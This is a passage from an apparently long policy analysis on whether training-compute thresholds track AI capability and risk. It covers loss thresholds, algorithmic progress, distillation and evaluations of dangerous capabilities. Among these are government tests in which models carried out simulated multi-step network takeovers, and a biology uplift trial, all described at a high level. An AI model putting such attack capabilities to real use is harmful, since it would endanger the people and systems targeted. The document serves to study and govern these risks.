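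- Nobody knows the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Near the floor, he expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence.

Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, soon reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement on his blog, thezvi. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test. The numbers are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman suggested that other companies might have to report the loss per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

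Microsoft's run used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, which is an assumption and not a published figure, the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and would have been allowed under a ceiling of 10^26.

Some developers might need far more compute than others to reach the same loss. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that its model's pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient, measured in FLOP, as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model. Microsoft AI normally measures efficiency by how much compute a rival method would need to match a model's loss. If the claim is right and uses that definition, an ability that appeared at the same loss in both companies' models would take DeepSeek 4 to 12 times as much compute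 to reach. This is the best argument for looking at loss, because even a perfectly sharp threshold in loss would be spread across that range on a graph of compute that included both companies' models.

### Thresholds identified afterwards

Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the scale each capability would appear. The lack of predictions matters because any quantity that changes as AI improves will have some value when a new ability appears. One could match the same abilities to the date, or to the size of OpenAI's research budget, and call those values thresholds too.

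Besides differing in loss, OpenAI's later models had newer post-training than its earlier ones and generally reasoned for longer. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results, but asks how much of the correlation with loss exists because everything improves over time. To show that research mathematics begins at about 0.76, OpenAI would need several models with slightly higher losses that received the same post-training and failed. Without that evidence, the ability could have begun anywhere between the last failed model's loss and 0.76, or could have come mainly from some other change.

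Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has the advantage of being made in advance. But he says he doesn't know which abilities will appear there, so almost any impressive new ability could count as a success. A useful prediction would name an ability that models currently lack, a test for it, and the loss at which models should begin to pass it.

Microsoft's model offers a better test. If loss largely determines what post-training can bring out, MAI-2 Base should have abilities similar to those of GPT-5.6 Sol once Microsoft has post-trained it comparably. In mid-October 2026, Exame reported that post-training was still under way. A large difference in cyber ability, for example, would count against the theory, unless Microsoft's post-training was much worse. A close match would support the theory only modestly, since two large companies using similar methods might produce similar models anyway.

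### When loss barely moved

The record between 2023 and 2025 is evidence against the idea that loss tracks ability. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell quickly in 2026. Between those two models, the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, rose from 125.8 to 153.8. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason at length.

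Pachocki's idea of latent capabilities is compatible with this. On that account, GPT-4's loss was low enough to make productive step-by-step reasoning possible, and OpenAI spent the following years learning to exploit it. Loss would then limit what post-training could achieve but would not determine when anyone achieved it.

But this makes loss much less useful as a warning. If the abilities a model can acquire at a loss of 0.91 may take from a few weeks to three years to appear, a government that tracked only loss would see no change while the danger grew. The account is also harder to test. One test would be to give GPT-4's base model the post-training of 2026 and see which abilities still failed to appear. Those would be the most likely to need a lower loss. OpenAI's post reports no such experiment.

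The flat stretch might also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different tokenizers produce systematic differences in measured loss. Suppose the old tokenizer divided some code into 1,000 tokens and the new one divided it into 900 longer ones. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token adds up to 910 over the whole text. A later model with the same loss per token would total only 819, so it predicts the text better even though the graph shows no progress. If OpenAI made no correction and the new tokens are longer, loss improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than the graph shows. But if all the models since GPT-4o use the same tokenizer, the change could not explain the later fall.

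According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the graph's overall shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. Testing every model on the same code removes some of the random variation between them, but a narrow improvement, such as training on more code similar to the test sample, could still sharply lower the loss on a small sample from one company's codebase without making a model much better at anything else. Results on several kinds of text would help settle the matter. Microsoft AI, for example, combines nearly 40 collections of text, giving half the weight to code and the rest to science, mathematics, general knowledge and other languages.

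### What a window in loss means in compute

Even if abilities do depend on loss, a narrow range of loss need not be a narrow range of compute. Microsoft AI fits its scaling laws with the formula

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is compute, *E* is the floor, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. More compute reduces only the part of the loss above the floor. To go from one loss, *L*₁, to a lower one, *L*₂, with the same method, a developer must therefore multiply compute by

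((*L*₁ − *E*) / (*L*₂ − *E*))^(1/α).

A small α makes this multiplier very sensitive to the floor. If α is 0.05, the exponent 1/α is 20. With a floor of 0.5, lowering the loss from 0.70 to 0.68 cuts the reducible loss from 0.20 to 0.18, a ratio of 1.11, so the multiplier is about 8. With a floor of 0.6, the same change cuts the reducible loss from 0.10 to 0.08, a ratio of 1.25, so the multiplier is about 87.

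Pachocki says the floor is unknown and gives no value for α, so the figures below are illustrations, not estimates for OpenAI's models. The third column assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, the historical rate Heim and Koessler reported.

| Floor | Extra compute from 0.70 to 0.68, α = 0.05 | Time at fourfold yearly growth | The same step with α = 0.1 | Extra compute from 0.76 to 0.70, α = 0.05 |
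|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 5 months | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 8 times | 18 months | 2.9 times | 190 times |
| 0.6 | 87 times | 39 months | 9 times | 12,000 times |

A sharp threshold spans at most half an order of magnitude of compute. With α = 0.05, Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 is that narrow only if the floor is below about 0.34. With a floor of 0.6, the window spans almost two orders of magnitude. If new abilities arrived one after another across it, a graph of abilities against compute would show a gradual rise. But the window might only reflect Pachocki's uncertainty about where a single ability will appear. That ability could still appear within a narrow range of compute, somewhere unknown in the window.

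The distance to the window is even more uncertain than its width. A developer whose model has a loss of 0.76 might need 5 times or 12,000 times as much compute to reach 0.70, depending on the floor. Even someone who knew that a dangerous ability began at 0.70 could not convert that loss into a compute ceiling without good estimates of *E* and α. A developer could make those estimates from a series of smaller runs, but they would apply only to its own method and test text.

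Past progress gives a rough check on these numbers. With α = 0.05 and an unchanged method, reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute with no floor, 9,000 times with a floor of 0.5, and 560,000 times with a floor of 0.6. At fourfold yearly growth, compute would have increased only about 160-fold between early 2023 and late 2026. So if the floor is 0.5 or higher, either α is larger than 0.05 or better methods and data caused much of the fall. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute. To the extent that research caused the fall, any ability that depends on a given loss will now appear in smaller training runs.

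## Does a fixed amount of compute keep the same meaning over time?

Even if risk began at a sharp threshold, the compute needed to reach it would fall over time, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data that let them reach the same capability with less compute. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP gives a result that used to take 3 × 10^25. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data, and they disagree widely about how fast it happens.

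### Three estimates of the drift

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fitted a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as multiplying a model's parameters and training data by constant factors. In the best fit, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers only pretraining and its data end before reasoning models arrived.

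To include newer models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score, which they fitted to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score, *C*, depends on its training compute, *F*, as follows:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family built to one recipe, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But small changes in *k* make a large difference to this result. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20, and the whole range runs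 from 1 to 50.

The highest of the three estimates is 16 to 60 times a year, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of more advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took a series of scores on a composite benchmark and, for each score, drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average of the lines. Some lines rest on only two or three models, and individual results ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Scher's overall guess is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

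A commenter on the post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models reduce training compute partly by using more compute when they run. But the commenter's forecast was not very different from Scher's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, scored 65.9 on the benchmark in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later a model would reach 65 with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23, which is still a thirteenfold fall.

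The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, or how fast the compute requirement falls once some model has an ability. Followers know that the ability is possible, may have learned how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Frontier progress, or how fast the best models would improve if their compute stayed fixed, is probably slower. The catch-up rate is relevant to a ceiling meant to contain an ability that already exists, while the frontier rate is more relevant if no model has the ability yet.

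After reviewing these and other estimates, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* settles on about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Some of the statistical models assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If that is wrong, the true rate could be as much as nine times lower. A simpler comparison also implies a lower rate, of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU.

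The table shows how the compute required for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall at four rates. The last column gives the time until the requirement has fallen by half an order of magnitude, the full width of a sharp threshold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | Months to fall by half an order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 |
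| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 5 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a sharp threshold moves by its own width in about a year. The tenfold safety buffer that Heim and Koessler suggested would last 25 months at a threefold rate per year, 15 months at sixfold and 10 months at sixteenfold. The uncertainty also grows with time. Two years ahead, the compute required at the threefold rate is 28 times that required at the sixteenfold rate.

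The faster rates may not last. If the compute needed for a given ability fell 16-fold each year, an ability only just within reach of a 10^26 FLOP training run would, within two years, take about as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. Scher's trend lines mostly cover less than two years, and many of the abilities they track were well behind the frontier by the end of that period.

### Would a ceiling slow the drift?

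GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would have risen roughly a millionfold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests two explanations, with different implications for a ceiling.

Better data may explain most of the gain in what models trained with a fixed amount of compute can do. Developers used to train on raw web text. They now filter it heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. A ceiling on compute would do little to stop such improvements in data.

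The other explanation is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, developers made much of their measured progress by running a few old ideas at ever larger scales, and would make less under a ceiling on compute. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000 figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

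*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually levels off if compute stops growing. The paper also suggests that if compute were limited for a long time, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as some university labs already do. In the year before Epoch AI's review, models improved without much growth in training compute, and the review's author thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. A ceiling on compute would therefore probably slow the drift in what a fixed amount of compute can achieve, but not stop it.

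The meaning of a fixed amount of compute may also change unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. A regulator who lowered a compute ceiling by the same factor every year could be too strict for several years and then far too lenient after one such change.

### How GPT-5 overtook a larger model

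Most estimates of algorithmic progress largely leave out post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Single post-training techniques have typically improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, according to figures Epoch AI collected. The first reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute.

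OpenAI's releases in 2025 show how far this can go. GPT-4.5 came out in February and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Had GPT-5 kept to the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

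GPT-5 was nevertheless clearly better. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The difference of 0.56 is about what the best models gain in a year. Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the compute OpenAI would have needed to close the gap by scaling up GPT-4.5 without changing its methods. With *k* at 0.168, that is *e*^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times as much. The *k* values of the separate Llama families give anything from 16 to 106 times. These values come from Meta's models and may not fit OpenAI's, but GPT-4.5 would clearly have needed more compute to match GPT-5. A ceiling set between the two models' training compute would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the more capable model.

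Part of GPT-5's advantage came from inference compute, since it reasons at length before answering. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If the tradeoff works equally well in reverse, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each task. *Beyond Training* uses the same two training figures to illustrate how a developer could stay under a threshold.

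Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Scher doubts that such costs would stop many attackers. In one experiment he cites, language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. A hundredfold increase would bring that to $2,400, which many criminals could afford. The cost would matter more for an attack that kept many copies of a model working for weeks.

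Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can cut training compute even further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of its training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as Heim and Koessler note, but this is usually far less than the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

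Distillation can only pass on abilities that a stronger model already has, which limits how far it can weaken a ceiling. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing abilities with less compute but cannot make a new run of 10^25 FLOP more capable than before. The effect of a ceiling therefore depends heavily on when governments impose it. If they set it at the size of the largest existing run, developers have no stronger model to learn from, but if they set it lower, developers could use the existing larger models to recover much of what the ceiling was supposed to prevent.

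### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available first filter for finding models that regulators should examine. They knew that efficiency was improving, but expected the link between compute and risk to change gradually, leaving time to adjust the threshold. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the language model developer Cohere, thought the link was too weak and unstable for compute to serve as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her 2024 description of the link as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and her conclusion that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

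Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, gives examples of small models that outperformed much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Cohere's own Aya 23 beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because they use parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. The small models were also newer, so the examples are better evidence that compute thresholds go out of date than that compute is a poor guide to capability at any one time.

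Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of a first filter, which is only to pick out models for testing. The tests can then clear any that are harmless. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a similar case that year, arguing that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be ruinous for start-ups. It also claimed that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

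GPT-5 is strong evidence against that last claim, and it supports Hooker. Scher's estimate of catch-up progress also supports Hooker, even if the true rate is near the bottom of his range. A threshold that loses its meaning within a year or two is hard to defend if lawmakers need about that long to change it.

GPT-4.5's performance, on the other hand, supports Heim and Koessler. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of one another and so used similar methods. GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and improved on it by at least as much as the trend predicted. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms to the progress of language models between 2012 and 2023, which also supports Heim and Koessler.

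Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to the relative abilities of models built with similar methods at about the same time, but a poor one for models from different years. A threshold used as a filter can tolerate some errors because testing follows, but one used as a ceiling, with no testing afterward, bans harmless models above the line and misses dangerous ones below it.

### Old abilities spread while new ones appear

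Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling compute requirements. Under the access effect, a model with a given ability costs less to train, so more people can train one. Under the performance effect, anyone with a fixed budget can train a better model than before. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach new abilities first, even as their older ones spread to other developers.

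Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train, which a leading company can use, while a smaller group can use only 10^24. If requirements fall 6 times a year, the smaller group can train a model with that ability after about two and a half years. By then, the leader's 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^28 at the start, and may have produced abilities that nobody had foreseen. This assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. In practice, leaders have increased spending faster than others and kept some methods secret, which widens the gap. Releasing a model's weights closes it at once. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects abilities at the frontier to become widely available in less than a year, partly because open models that run on a personal computer are not far behind.

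Pilz and colleagues see the delay between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread as a chance to prepare, because leading developers can warn governments and help build defences before others catch up. A ceiling on training compute could shorten that delay. Once better methods had reduced the compute needed for an ability to the level of the ceiling, every developer able to afford the largest permitted run could gain that ability at about the same time, unless some had kept their methods secret.

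The access effect also makes a ceiling harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* warns that falling compute requirements would eventually allow dangerous training on clusters too small for governments to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough for such training, limiting compute would probably be impossible.

### A threshold with a date

A threshold can still mean something if it comes with a date and a description of the methods. Someone could say, for example, that with the techniques known in October 2026, models gain a certain ability at about 10^26 FLOP. A precise statement would also specify the post-training, the inference compute allowed for each task, and which stronger models were available for distillation, and it would need regular revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to change a threshold's value and replace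 the metric. Better methods are a reason to lower the value, but Heim and Koessler note that regulators might have reason to raise it if models of a given size turned out to pose little risk.

Restricting research would make such a figure last longer. MIRI has proposed doing this alongside limits on compute, and Pilz and colleagues mention moratoria on specific areas of research as a possible last resort. If restrictions slowed progress from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 2, a sharp threshold would take 20 months to move by its own width instead of 8. Even a complete halt to new research would leave some drift, because developers would still be learning to use existing methods well, and cheaper chips would let people buy more inference. Chips are getting cheaper slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computation a dollar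 buys grows about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost nine years.

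## Which dangerous capabilities have risen steeply, and which gradually?

Of the dangerous capabilities that researchers have measured in some detail, the ability to carry out cyber attacks has risen the most steeply. Models can also now do much longer tasks on their own, though their reliability falls gradually as tasks get longer. Persuasion has risen slowly with scale. For help with biological weapons, the best evidence is a single laboratory trial, which can't show whether the capability has risen steeply or gradually.

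Researchers plot most of these measurements against a model's release date. Developers have not published the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, and outside estimates are scarce, so the shape of each curve against compute is partly inferred from its shape over time. At its historical growth rate of fourfold a year, training compute takes ten months to grow by half an order of magnitude, the width of a sharp threshold. So an ability that took three years to become dangerous probably rose gradually. One that took six months might have had a sharp threshold.

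Better methods complicate this conversion. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then their effect combined with the growth in compute is equivalent to multiplying compute by 24 each year. At that rate, half an order of magnitude takes about four months. And when a model improves with little or no extra training compute, as GPT-5 did, a graph of ability against compute looks almost vertical. A ceiling on compute could not make use of that steepness, because compute did not cause it.

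### Cyber attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a small corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

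The first Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps than Opus 4.6 on average, and it was the first model to finish a complete attack. Small gains at each step would produce some of this contrast, since they multiply across 32 steps. But if all the steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, would finish about one attack in five, and Opus 4.6 finished none in ten. That could be bad luck, or a few especially hard steps may have stopped it. If hard steps were the reason, a modest improvement at those steps could have been enough for Mythos Preview to reach the rest of the attack.

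Ten attempts leave wide margins of error. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six with a rate between about 26% and 88%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on this test could therefore be due to chance, although the difference between none in ten and six in ten probably isn't. The later version also completed a second simulation, aimed at industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before, and the first version had completed only part of it.

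AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability can happen without a new model release. It does not say how the two versions differed. If the only difference was that the later one had more post-training, a limit on pretraining compute could not have allowed one and prohibited the other.

AISI also uses shorter challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. If training compute grew fourfold that year, it rose by 0.6 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the width of a sharp threshold. If methods also became six times as efficient, the combined gain was equivalent to almost 1.4 orders of magnitude of compute.

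To track progress across many tasks, AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert takes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for 80% reliability on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, with ten security professionals found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

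A steady doubling time means gradual growth, but growth this fast can still produce a large change within a narrow range of compute. If the doubling time is 4.7 months and compute grows fourfold each year, the time horizon gets about four times longer for each half order of magnitude of compute. That could take the danger from negligible to unacceptable if most serious attacks take an expert between one and four days, but not if they range from an hour to several months.

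Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. About eight months later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. On the 4.7-month trend, a 16-minute horizon would have grown to just under an hour in that time. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one. It has only six tasks that long, and hardly any human timings for them.

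This is the best candidate in the public record for a sharp threshold, but no one outside Anthropic can confirm it without the compute figures. The rise in complete attacks would fit the definition only if Mythos Preview used at most about three times as much training compute as Opus 4.6 and the extra compute, rather than better methods, caused the rise.

The results also depend heavily on inference compute. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on the simulated network, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. Results on the shorter tasks understate what models can do because AISI capped them at 2.5 million tokens. Without that cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

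All of these targets were easier than many real ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models started with network access and were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Since real organisations range from almost undefended to very well defended, the number a model could successfully attack would probably rise more gradually than its success on one simulated network.

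### Long autonomous work

AISI borrowed the idea of time horizons from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems can work on their own. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The ability to do long tasks matters mainly for what it makes possible, such as running an attack for days without supervision or automating AI research.

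METR first found that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete with 50% reliability, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the new collection, the estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend between them steeper.

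The result also depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had measured a month earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 53 minutes and 32 minutes. The best 50% horizon had therefore risen by two thirds in a month, while Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

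METR's formula makes it possible to estimate how quickly success on a task of fixed length rises as models improve. It gives a model's probability of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls with length. For Opus 4.5, a factor of 11 between the two horizons implies that β is about 0.58. If later models have the same β, the 50% horizon has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/β), or about 1,800, to take success on a given length of task from 10% to 90%. That is almost 11 doublings.

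This probably overstates how gradual the rise is. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. In March, METR (2026) tried removing them for Opus 4.6 by counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Across recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Applying both of these maximum changes to Opus 4.5 would shrink the factor of 11 between its two horizons to about 3.5. Success would then rise from 10% to 90% over slightly fewer than 6 doublings.

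The table converts these doublings into orders of magnitude of training compute, assuming that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Width of the rise, original curve | Width of the rise, steepest adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Every width is greater than half an order of magnitude, so on these assumptions the ability to do long tasks rises gradually. If training compute had only doubled each year, all the widths would halve, and the smallest would just meet the definition of a sharp threshold. But slower growth in compute would mean better methods caused more of the progress.

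The gradual curve is an average over many tasks, and success on a single task may rise more steeply. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the gentle slope therefore comes from differences between tasks of similar length. If danger depended on one task, models might go from always failing to nearly always succeeding within a much narrower range of compute than the table shows.

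METR is also running out of hard tasks. It calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and it has human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A few tasks can change the results considerably. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. So a smooth trend in software does not show when models will be able to carry out an unfamiliar real-world operation.

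### Help with biological weapons

AISI reports that leading models now do far better on its biology questions than people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38%. But making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill, which such questions don't measure.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with the practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the procedures. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

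In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it, a difference too small to mean much. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI slightly hindering novices to more than doubling their success. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of novices succeeded at these without AI, this implies a success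 rate of about 9% with it, with an interval from 5% to 16%.

AI had a more consistent effect on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Similarly, in cyber attack tests before Mythos Preview, models got further through the simulated network without finishing. Complete success followed soon afterwards, but it might take much longer in biology, where the remaining obstacles include manual skill. Both groups in the biology study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

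Some of the obstacles might disappear quickly, though. Models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials for one of the hardest tasks, a kind of mistake that a better model or a specialised tool could avoid. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology tools already make fewer such errors, and that people are getting better at using AI. They warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do. The trial also did not test everything a weapon-maker would need, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

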